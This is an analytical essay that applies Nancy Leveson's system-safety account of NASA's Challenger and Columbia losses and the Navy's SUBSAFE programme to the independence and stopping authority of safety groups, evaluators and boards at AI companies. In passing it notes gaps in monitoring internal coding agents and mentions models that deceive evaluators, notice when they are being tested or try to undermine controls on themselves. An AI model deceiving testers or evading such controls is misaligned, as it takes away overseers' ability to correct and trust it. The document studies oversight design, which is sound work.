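# Safety Groups Without Independence or the Power to Stop Work: Nancy Leveson's Argument and AI Companies

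## Leveson's account of accidents and the two shuttle losses

Nancy Leveson is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She works on system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a system as a whole rather than in its separate parts. Most organisations that run dangerous technology have a safety function, made up of people and committees whose job is to find hazards and make sure somebody controls them. Leveson argues that a serious accident becomes likely when the safety function depends on the programme it checks and cannot stop it. Her main evidence comes from NASA, the American space agency, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have safety teams,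 review committees and outside evaluators, so the same questions about dependence and power apply. Few writers on AI governance cite Leveson by name, though some have reached similar conclusions in other ways.

### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, in which a part breaks or a person makes a mistake and each failure sets off the next. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) starts instead from safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for a system to stay safe, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. In her model, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to enforce such a constraint.

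The simplest controller in the book is a thermostat. It sends a command to turn the heating on or off, and a sensor sends back the temperature as feedback. The command depends on what Leveson calls a process model, the controller's picture of the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature, the target and a rule or two about how temperature changes. Suppose someone mounts the sensor above a radiator. The sensor measures the air around it correctly and the thermostat switches the heating off as designed, but the far side of the room stays cold. No part has failed, but the command is wrong because the process model does not match the room. Leveson lists four ways control can go wrong: the controller gives an unsafe command, omits a necessary one, gives the right one at the wrong time, or stops too soon or carries on too long.

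Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but their designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

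Leveson applies the same loop to people, in a safety control structure for a whole industry that runs from legislators and regulators through company management down to operators and machines. Policies, standards and budgets go down this hierarchy as commands, and status reports, risk assessments and incident reports come back up as feedback. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well crews maintain the safety equipment, and the chief executive needs a less detailed picture of all the refineries. Neither can inspect every valve, so each picture is only as good as the reports behind it. A safety group helps to set the constraints and also supplies much of the feedback. When it reports nothing, its managers don't notice that information is missing and keep using the picture they already have.

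This is why an accident can occur even when no one breaks a rule. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated tap water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to tell the responsible ministries about bacteria in the water, and officials who received no bad reports thought the supply was in better condition than it was. This feedback could be lost without anyone breaking a rule. The group argues that in most accidents, a series of decisions that each seemed safe reduces the margin of safety. STAMP also allows for disobedience, as when an operator ignores a sound instruction. The Challenger record contains both decisions that seemed safe and some disobedience.

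### Challenger: nobody thought to invite the safety staff

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers and managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and Morton Thiokol, which made them, had discussed by teleconference whether to launch in cold weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported later in 1986, and its chapter on safety staff was titled "The Silent Safety Program". The commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative or a reliability engineer to the teleconference, and that the team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety member either. The commissioners noticed the gap when they realised that,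 in many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned the safety staff's approval or objections.

The failure to raise safety problems had begun long before that evening. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one case of trouble with the O-rings in the joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the flights showed erosion or escaping gas. Spotting such a trend is routine work for a reliability office, but nobody did it. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, told the Commission that when the data is properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you". In 1983 NASA had also shortened the list of problems that the project offices had to report to the shuttle programme office at Johnson Space Center in Houston, and flight-safety problems were among those removed. Johnson's director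 of safety had submitted the change to streamline the paperwork.

That change was within the rules, but other lapses broke them. After a flight in 1985 badly eroded a booster seal, Marshall placed a launch constraint, a formal notice of a problem serious enough to justify not flying, on the next six flights. It did not inform the programme office, although NASA's procedures required it to. Much of the paperwork described the joint that later failed as having a working backup seal, even though NASA had since 1982 classed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. In STAMP's terms, some managers' process model wrongly included a working backup seal. The Commission concluded that these managers had decided to launch on incomplete and sometimes misleading information.

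No safety staff were on the telephone call, but whether they would have changed the outcome is a matter of judgement. The Commission traced four of the five communication failures described by the shuttle's programme manager to faults in the safety programme, and judged that a well-staffed and well-supported safety organisation "might well have avoided" them. Simply inviting a safety engineer to the call would probably have done little. NASA's Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth. An engineer with so little time for the shuttle would have had little to set against the booster engineers' own figures.

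### Columbia: safety staff in the room

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Sixteen days later the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam.

Camera analysts saw the strike on film the day after launch, and engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out the damage. They needed a picture of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department could have tried to take. The Board counted three requests for such images and eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage, three of which involved safety officials. Michael Card, a manager in the safety office at NASA headquarters, raised the matter with a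 safety colleague at Johnson and then with the agency's head of safety, but neither conversation led to action. A week later Card discussed an offer of military imagery with the head of space flight, William Readdy. The mission's managers had already concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight, so Readdy accepted the offer only on a low-priority, "not-to-interfere" basis, and no one took the pictures.

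"Silent" is a little unfair to Card, who did speak, though to no effect. It better describes the safety desk that supported mission control, whose log for the whole flight mentions the foam twice. The second entry records a colleague asking whether any safety staff had been involved in judging the strike safe. The answer was that one engineer from the safety contractor had been involved and had agreed with the analysis. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (2004), Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld highlighted the Board's description of the safety staff as "present but passive", meaning that they attended the meetings on the foam and went along with the conclusions.

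According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, mission managers dismissed the Debris Assessment Team's doubts and relied on a specialist in heat-resistant tiles who was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's front edge. The Board found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe before managers would seek images, whereas the usual rule is that those who call it safe must prove it. Some team members told investigators that they feared ridicule if they raised contrary views. However, the team had sent its request for images through engineering management rather than to the mission's managers, who took it for a wish rather than an operational need. After members discounted a computer prediction of deep damage, the team concluded in its own presentation on 24 January that there was no safety-of-flight issue. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, wrote two days later that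 they had wrongly left the head of the mission team thinking the analysis was complete. The safety staff were supposed to question the assumptions behind the team's presentation, but they did not. An outsider with the standing to do so might have exposed how uncertain its conclusion was.

The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation because NASA had created a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger. Instead, it found the "silent safety" system of 1986 again. Safety staff, who had been missing from the Challenger teleconference, did attend the Columbia meetings seventeen years later, but their presence evidently wasn't enough to produce a challenge.

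### Three principles for a safety organisation

What would? Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld set out three principles:

1. System safety needs a direct link to the people who make decisions, and influence over what they decide.
2. It needs independence from project management, but not from engineering.
3. It needs direct channels of communication to most parts of the organisation.

The principles come from Leveson's 1995 textbook *Safeware*, so she did not devise them to fit the Columbia accident. Each protects a different part of the control loop. A direct link gets feedback to the controller. Independence prevents the managers under scrutiny from altering that feedback on the way, which they can do without ill intent when their programme pays for the safety staff, as it did at NASA. Wide channels let the safety group learn what is happening.

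The qualification in the second principle matters because safety engineers benefit from distance from the schedule but have little to contribute if they are also cut off from the technical work. NASA had put system safety inside its quality assurance offices, which engineers held in low regard and which worked apart from the people who designed and modified the shuttle. Safety staff then had to either approve the engineers' analysis or argue in committee against people who nearly always knew more.

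Leveson holds to this position in *Engineering a Safer World*, published seven years later, and puts parts of it more strongly. She calls quality assurance "the worst place" for safety, because putting it there turns it into an audit of finished work. She describes NASA's safety staff before the Columbia loss as "neither fully independent nor sufficiently influential". She also warns against the opposite arrangement, in which safety is everybody's responsibility. The American ballistic missile programme of the 1950s took that approach and had a large number of incidents, many of them at the interfaces between subsystems. Leveson acknowledges that her principles can conflict, since a safety group can lose its objectivity if it is too close to a project and lose track of the work if it is too distant. She recommends layered working groups like those of the Navy's Aegis weapon system, in which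 safety leads from the contractor and the Navy met regularly and also reported to a separate Navy review board. She adds that no single design is right for every organisation, so the principles are more useful for assessing an existing structure than for designing a new one.

Most of the facts in the 2004 paper come from the Board's report. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld add their own experience of NASA, including Leveson's time on its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and conversations with its current and former safety engineers. Outsiders cannot check this material, but few other commentators had anything like it. Their main addition is the argument that NASA had lost its expertise in system safety, which deals with how the whole system might become dangerous even when every part works, rather than how each part might fail. By 2001 the shuttle programme no longer required Boeing, which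 did its hazard analysis under contract, to consider the shuttle as a whole. The engineering and safety centre that NASA founded after the accident also had no system-safety engineering, so a better-placed safety office could still have been looking for the wrong things. They also model how safety efforts shrink as pressure and apparent success build up.

Leveson's view differs from both of the theories that sociologists usually apply to such disasters. Normal Accident Theory, which Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where failures spread quickly. Researchers on High Reliability Organisations reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control stay safe through training, shared priorities and backups. Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic, because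 the only engineering remedy he considers is adding backups, and he neglects designs that remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts. They find the second theory too simple. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and work with technology they understand almost completely, whereas the shuttle flew with over 3,000 waivers, which are formal permissions to operate without meeting a safety requirement. Accidents can also result from interactions between people and parts that are each reliable, as on the Mars lander. The Board viewed both theories more favourably and borrowed from each. The choice between them matters for safety groups because Perrow's theory implies that no reorganisation could have made the shuttle safe for long, while the other implies that good habits might have been enough.

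Leveson's writings seem to disagree on whether safety conflicts with performance. Dulac and colleagues fault the High Reliability researchers for assuming that everyone in an organisation can agree to put safety first, when safety often conflicts with performance. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls the belief in such a conflict a myth, since accidents ruin companies and safer operations tend to run better. The two statements are compatible because she allows that the goals can appear to conflict in the short term even where they agree over the long term. A manager deciding whether to launch feels the effects of a delay that week, while the hazard may not hurt anyone for years. The case for independence rests on this difference in timing, and it applies even to managers who care about safety, as Leveson believes most do.

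## Independence: who pays, appoints and informs the safety group

Even if nobody tells a safety group to keep quiet, it can lose its independence when the programme it checks funds it, or when that programme's managers appoint its members or choose the standards and data it must use. NASA's shuttle safety staff had several of these problems at once, and outside reviewers had told the agency about them before Columbia's final flight.

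### How NASA's projects bought safety

NASA's field centres organised system safety in what Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld call a weak matrix. Safety engineers belonged to a centre's safety and quality office, and only a dotted line on the organisation chart connected them to the projects. A project "purchased" their time from that office, so it got as much safety work as its manager wanted and could afford. The safety organisation still appeared on the chart after losing most of its influence, which could give people false comfort.

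The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the experts who were supposed to oversee programmes depended on those programmes for their pay. A safety office that made itself unwelcome could expect programmes to buy fewer hours of its work, even if no manager threatened anyone. The Board thought that pressure over cost and schedule could "easily and unintentionally" influence safety discussions.

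NASA had had this problem since the early 1960s, when the human spaceflight programme funded the agency's first reliability office. That office was gone from the organisation chart by 1963. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters but funded the field centres' safety offices much as before. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, because the field offices got most of their money from the activities they were meant to check. Its auditors suggested that most of NASA's safety managers believed central funding would make them independent. NASA never introduced central funding, and in 2003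 the Board found the same fault.

NASA's project managers controlled the safety standards as well as the money. The standards worked more like guidelines, and each programme decided which to apply and how to adapt them. The Navy is stricter in SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme it began after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. A SUBSAFE programme manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from two other organisations, one with the final say on technical requirements and one that verifies compliance.

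In 1996 NASA handed much of the safety work to a contractor, United Space Alliance. Under the Space Flight Operations Contract, this one company oversaw both production and safety and also managed costs. NASA kept what it called "insight", which meant following safety through reviews and metrics. The agency gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections, and many of its experienced engineers changed jobs. The harm was not obvious at first, and an advisory panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire found no unacceptable new risk when it reviewed the contract in November 1996. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the contractor's goals could conflict with the programme's and that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough.

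By 2003 the chief of the shuttle division in Johnson Space Center's safety office represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, and also advised the programme's manager on safety. Before each launch, the chief ran the review that was supposed to give headquarters a separate view of the risks, and so had to assess the division's own work.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

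OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of leaders from across the company. It reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards to the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, asked how independent the group was. Caputo, a lawyer, used a test of independence from American administrative law and did not refer to Leveson or NASA. The leaders of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank is funded by interest on government securities instead of by Congress.

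Caputo found that the SAG had none of this protection. OpenAI's chief executive chose its members and chair after consulting the board, and membership rotated every year, which made it hard for the group to build institutional memory. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied on groups he controlled for its information. If the staff who tested a model thought it dangerous and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing.

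OpenAI revised the rules six months later. The table compares Caputo's proposals with the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks.

| | Caputo's proposal | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The board ratifies members | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair |
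| Removal | Members have protection against removal | Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew; the rules mention no protection |
| Money | A separate fund that does not depend on the company's growth | Leadership provides the resources |
| Information | The safety group reports directly to the board | The board's safety committee can require reports from leadership |

OpenAI adopted none of the four. On appointments it moved slightly the other way, since the new rules do not mention consulting the board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to these rules for how the company decides on releases. The rules may have changed since, because OpenAI had said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached "Critical" capability, and GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cybersecurity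 in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The arrangement differs slightly from NASA's weak matrix. The chief executive stands above the team that builds any one model, so a product manager who dislikes the SAG's questions cannot choose to pay for less of its work. But the SAG depends on the chief executive, who also decides whether to release the model and answers for the company's revenue. The chief executive can also delegate the role, and the rules do not rule out giving it to an executive in charge of the product under review.

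The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leadership decides on them. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than any that applied to NASA's projects, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

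The SAG is better placed to get information than NASA's safety staff were. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said in August 2026 that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the company's head of safety. If so, the people who assess the dangers do not work for the people who sell the model. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for sensitive material. The SAG may seek an outside expert's opinion but does not have to.

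Caputo's proposals would help most with appointments and with what reaches the board. Protection against removal might achieve less than intended, because SAG members have other jobs at OpenAI and could keep their seats while losing their prospects in the company. Longer terms may matter more. The director of Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most schedules that anyone might want to protect. Caputo also doubts that formal protections are enough by themselves, and therefore wants outside regulation too. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced.

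### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Outside evaluators do not depend on the company for their careers, but until recently they often saw little more than a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why that is too late. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by testing the model alone. Apollo Research also points out that models may recognise when they are being tested. Its reasoning is close to Leveson's view that safety staff should be free of schedule pressure but closely involved in the technical work, though Apollo Research reached it from experience with AI models.

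Anthropic was the first to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, what it calls employee-like access, in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a strict test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If none of that money comes from the companies it reviews, METR is in a far stronger position than NASA's field safety offices were.

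OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but gave them narrower access. Transluce's staff spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

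The assessors publish independently, but the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the company redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that in September the company published standards for outside assessors, consisting of four areas and seven principles. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish.

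Before METR's staff moved in, Anthropic had worked with them on several reviews of its risk reports. One of these, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers a February 2026 report and lists some of the evidence an outsider could obtain. METR read a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. This material came from Anthropic, so METR still relied on the company for much of what it knew. METR tries to mark where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions.

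Readers have to take part of such a judgement on trust. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. It also let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A safety office that can disclose that it saw more evidence than it can publish is in a better position than one that has to stay silent, though outsiders still cannot check its reasoning.

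*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last two objections seem more serious. The Columbia Board's model of an outside checker was the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies that Air Force rockets are ready for launch. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it followed each launch from the design stage onward, a much larger effort than that of METR's six people with borrowed laptops. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, though independent checking may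 account for only part of that gap because Air Force and commercial launches differ in other ways.

### Would a separate safety team be ignored?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks separation can be dangerous. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published in 2024 after OpenAI dissolved a safety research team, Ball argues that a separate safety group turns into an internal police force. Engineers and managers come to see it as an opponent and discount even its legitimate warnings. Ball cites both shuttle losses, saying that safety teams warned about the O-rings and the foam but others ignored them, partly because they saw safety as a formality.

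Ball's account of safety staff being ignored doesn't quite match what happened. No safety staff took part in the Challenger teleconference, and the doubts about Columbia's foam came mostly from engineers outside the safety offices. Michael Card, whose questions about the foam led nowhere, fits the account better than anyone else in the record.

Ball's general point holds despite the error, and Leveson would accept much of it. She too thought that NASA's safety engineers were easy to overlook because they worked apart from the designers. Her second principle addresses this by keeping safety staff inside engineering but outside project management. Ball concedes that some central oversight is essential, so the two disagree mainly about who should be in charge of the safety staff. A company that spreads them among its product teams and lets the product managers direct them ends their isolation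 but recreates the dependence found at NASA, without even the dotted line to a separate office.

The Navy's record is some evidence that Leveson's combination can work. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, and programme managers control neither those requirements nor the funding for safety. By 2003 the nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

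Her principle is harder to apply at an AI company because it assumes that one can tell engineering from project management. The researcher who leads a training run may be both its chief engineer and the person who promised a date. Ball adds that safety work and product work overlap, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it then made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A safety engineer who works on such a method is close to the technical work, as Leveson wants, but is also helping to get the product out on time.

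## Authority: who can stop a launch or a model

Independence lets a safety group reach its own view of a hazard, but somebody must also have the power to stop the work. The Presidential Commission that investigated Challenger tried to put that power at NASA headquarters by recommending a safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency, whose head would report to NASA's administrator. NASA opened the office in July 1986, and its first head soon began studies of in-flight problems, overtime and shortages of spare parts. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the head of the office never received the direct authority.

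By 2003 the head of the office handled safety policy, advice, coordination and budgets, while programmes and field centres did the safety work. Headquarters set the requirements, and the programmes and centres decided how to meet them. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that the office was responsible and accountable for safety but never had the authority to carry out those duties.

On paper, the office could presumably have stopped a launch by refusing to sign the Certificate of Flight Readiness, which cleared a shuttle to fly. But its information came from the review run by Johnson's shuttle safety chief, and the shuttle programme did not officially recognise that review. NASA also told the Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Board found that this was not true in practice, and that people sometimes disregarded calls for a safety "time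 out".

### The three keys

Writers on Columbia often quote the finding that nobody responsible for safety at NASA was both fully independent and able to "halt the progress of a critical mission element". The finding came from the Space Shuttle Competitive Sourcing Task Force, which was supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had asked the task force for advice on handing more of the shuttle's operation to private companies. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld cite the Board's report, where the sentence appears in a list of the task force's concerns. The Board said it shared those concerns and cited, in an endnote, a draft briefing of 12 July 2002, six months before Columbia's last flight.

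Covault (2002), in *Shuttle shakeup eyed for cost, safety goals*, described the task force's proposed remedy. NASA, its main contractor and a safety organisation outside NASA would each hold a "key", and a shuttle could fly only if all three agreed to certify it, so any one of them could stop a launch. The idea was central to the task force's plans for outsourcing. Government Executive's *Alternate Trajectories* (2003) summarises the task force's options, which ranged from a larger role for contractors to a company that would run human spaceflight under limited oversight. Every option included an independent safety office between the government and the contractor.

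One member of the task force told Covault that such an organisation could have prevented the loss of Challenger. Others thought a vote for the contractors would have been enough, because a NASA manager had overruled Morton Thiokol's objections to the launch. But according to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' objections at Marshall's urging and approved the launch in writing. Thiokol would therefore have voted to launch. A company is poorly placed to refuse when its main customer wants to fly, which is a good reason to give the power to stop a launch to somebody with no contract to lose.

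The Board said that the third key was "not a perfect solution" but did not explain why. It added that an independent safety function should be able to shut down preparations for a flight and to intervene after launch when something goes wrong. A launch key would not have helped Columbia once the foam had struck. It might have helped in the autumn of 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster and the programme cleared the next shuttle to fly anyway. The head of Columbia's mission management team later described the reasoning behind that clearance as "lousy", and a safety office with a key could have asked for better reasoning before the launch.

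The Board wanted NASA to create a technical authority that would be the only body able to grant waivers and would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to command the shuttle's whole safety organisation. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

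Such powers matter even when an organization has good managers. After a dispute over whether NASA should have sent a new crew to the International Space Station, the Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, told a congressional hearing that the system had not dealt with the problem by itself, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. He did not want NASA to depend on top managers stepping in a year or so later, once the pressures of cost and schedule had returned.

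### How the Navy divides the power

The Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them on what Leveson reports was a "not-to-delay" basis, so the inspection could not hold up the work. Fourteen percent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, but the Thresher sailed anyway. A court of inquiry concluded that a silver-brazed joint had failed and flooded the engine room. The "not-to-delay" condition resembles the "not-to-interfere" terms on which NASA later accepted help with photographing Columbia.

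SUBSAFE divides among three bodies the powers that the Columbia Board found together in the shuttle programme.

| Power | SUBSAFE | Shuttle programme in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting technical requirements and approving exceptions | An independent technical authority | The programme |
| Managing cost and schedule | A programme manager, who may choose only designs that the technical authority accepts | The programme |
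| Checking compliance | A separate safety and quality authority, which can challenge the other two | Safety offices that depended largely on the programme for money |

A submarine also needs what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts about the work that somebody else can verify. Without it, the submarine cannot get its certificate, even if the shipyard did the job well. In Columbia's case, by contrast, missing photographs counted against the engineers who were worried. Leveson adds that the division of powers works only because senior commanders support it. When programme managers complain that the requirements will make them miss their goals, the requirements stay in force.

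Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. It had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine by the time Leveson's book appeared in 2011. This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because Leveson lists only three losses between the end of the Second World War and 1963, so the rate had roughly halved before SUBSAFE existed. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have been expected to lose several more submarines over the next five decades, but it lost only one, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

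The USS Scorpion sank in 1968 without a SUBSAFE certificate. The Chief of Naval Operations, under Cold War pressure to shorten overhauls, had allowed the Navy to postpone the submarine's SUBSAFE inspections. The most likely cause of the loss was a torpedo that exploded inside the submarine. SUBSAFE covers only the watertightness of the hull and the ability to recover from flooding, and leaves weapons to other safety programmes. The loss is therefore weak evidence for the certificate, though it is often useful as a warning about exceptions.

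### Who can pause an AI model?

The most direct application of these methods to AI companies is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether people at an AI company could halt or reverse harmful changes by AI coding agents in time, using three methods, including the hazard analysis that Leveson developed from STAMP. The method most relevant to authority, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, works from a written plan of how an organisation should operate. For each command in the plan, the analyst asks who gives it, what feedback that person receives and what understanding of the system that person relies on.

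AI companies do not publish such a plan, so the group wrote one for a generic company. It drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports about their models, and Californian and European law. Where these sources did not specify who governs a control, it recorded a gap instead of guessing. It then compared the requirements the plan implied with outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts.

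The resulting model had 21 rows and produced about 50 findings about missing or inconsistent elements. The sources were fairly detailed on everyday controls, such as monitoring, code review and the restricted environments in which agents run. They were much thinner on who makes policy. Four kinds of action had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
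- reporting incidents
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's work

The group also found a named official who could expand a model's use by allowing temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but it found no equivalent official who could restrict a model's use. SUBSAFE does not have this imbalance, because the people who can approve an exception can also refuse one.

Even a person named to stop a model may act too late. In one of the group's scenarios, the safety staff correctly decide to shut down an agent, but the agent does harm before they can complete the procedure. In another, the warning is held up on its way to them. The group cites a delay of about 30 minutes in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which is a long time for software that can run commands continuously.

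These findings describe published documents, and the company in the model is hypothetical. Carlucci and colleagues say that real companies may have people in these roles without disclosing them, and that other analysts would probably draw the model differently. They also used a language model to help read the sources and checked its output by hand. The study therefore cannot show that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has the power to pause a model, but it does show how little an outsider can verify about that power, including whether the person who holds it depends on the product's success.

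### Boards, trusts and chief executives

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the power to halt public releases. In October 2025 the company reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments as a condition of letting the change go ahead. Under the agreement with California, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can also require safeguards, and it can block a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.

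Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the agreement. Kolter sat on the Foundation's board but was only an observer on the company's, which gave the chair some distance from commercial decisions. When OpenAI made the committee independent of its management in 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Paul Christiano, who was appointed later, once led alignment work at OpenAI and has warned for years that AI systems could take control from people.

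Under the task force's third key, a shuttle would have stayed on the ground until the safety organisation agreed to the launch. OpenAI's SSC can also stop a release, but the leadership makes the decision, and the model goes out unless the committee steps in. The committee therefore has to notice a problem in time, using information that comes largely from the company.

OpenAI's board had already used a much blunter power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Its legal right to do so was not in serious doubt, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the board gave way within five days. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety, so this was only an indirect test of safety powers. It did show that staff and investors can make a formal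 power very hard to use. Halting one release would be easier for them to accept than losing their chief executive, though the delay would still hurt many of the same people.

Anthropic spreads authority differently. Carlucci and colleagues list the governance roles in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which include a Responsible Scaling Officer and oversight by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Trust elects a majority of the directors and that its trustees may not directly hold shares in Anthropic. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust can choose directors who take safety seriously, but that is a slow way to stop a model. Day to day, much depends on the board and on executives,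 some of whom are also founders.

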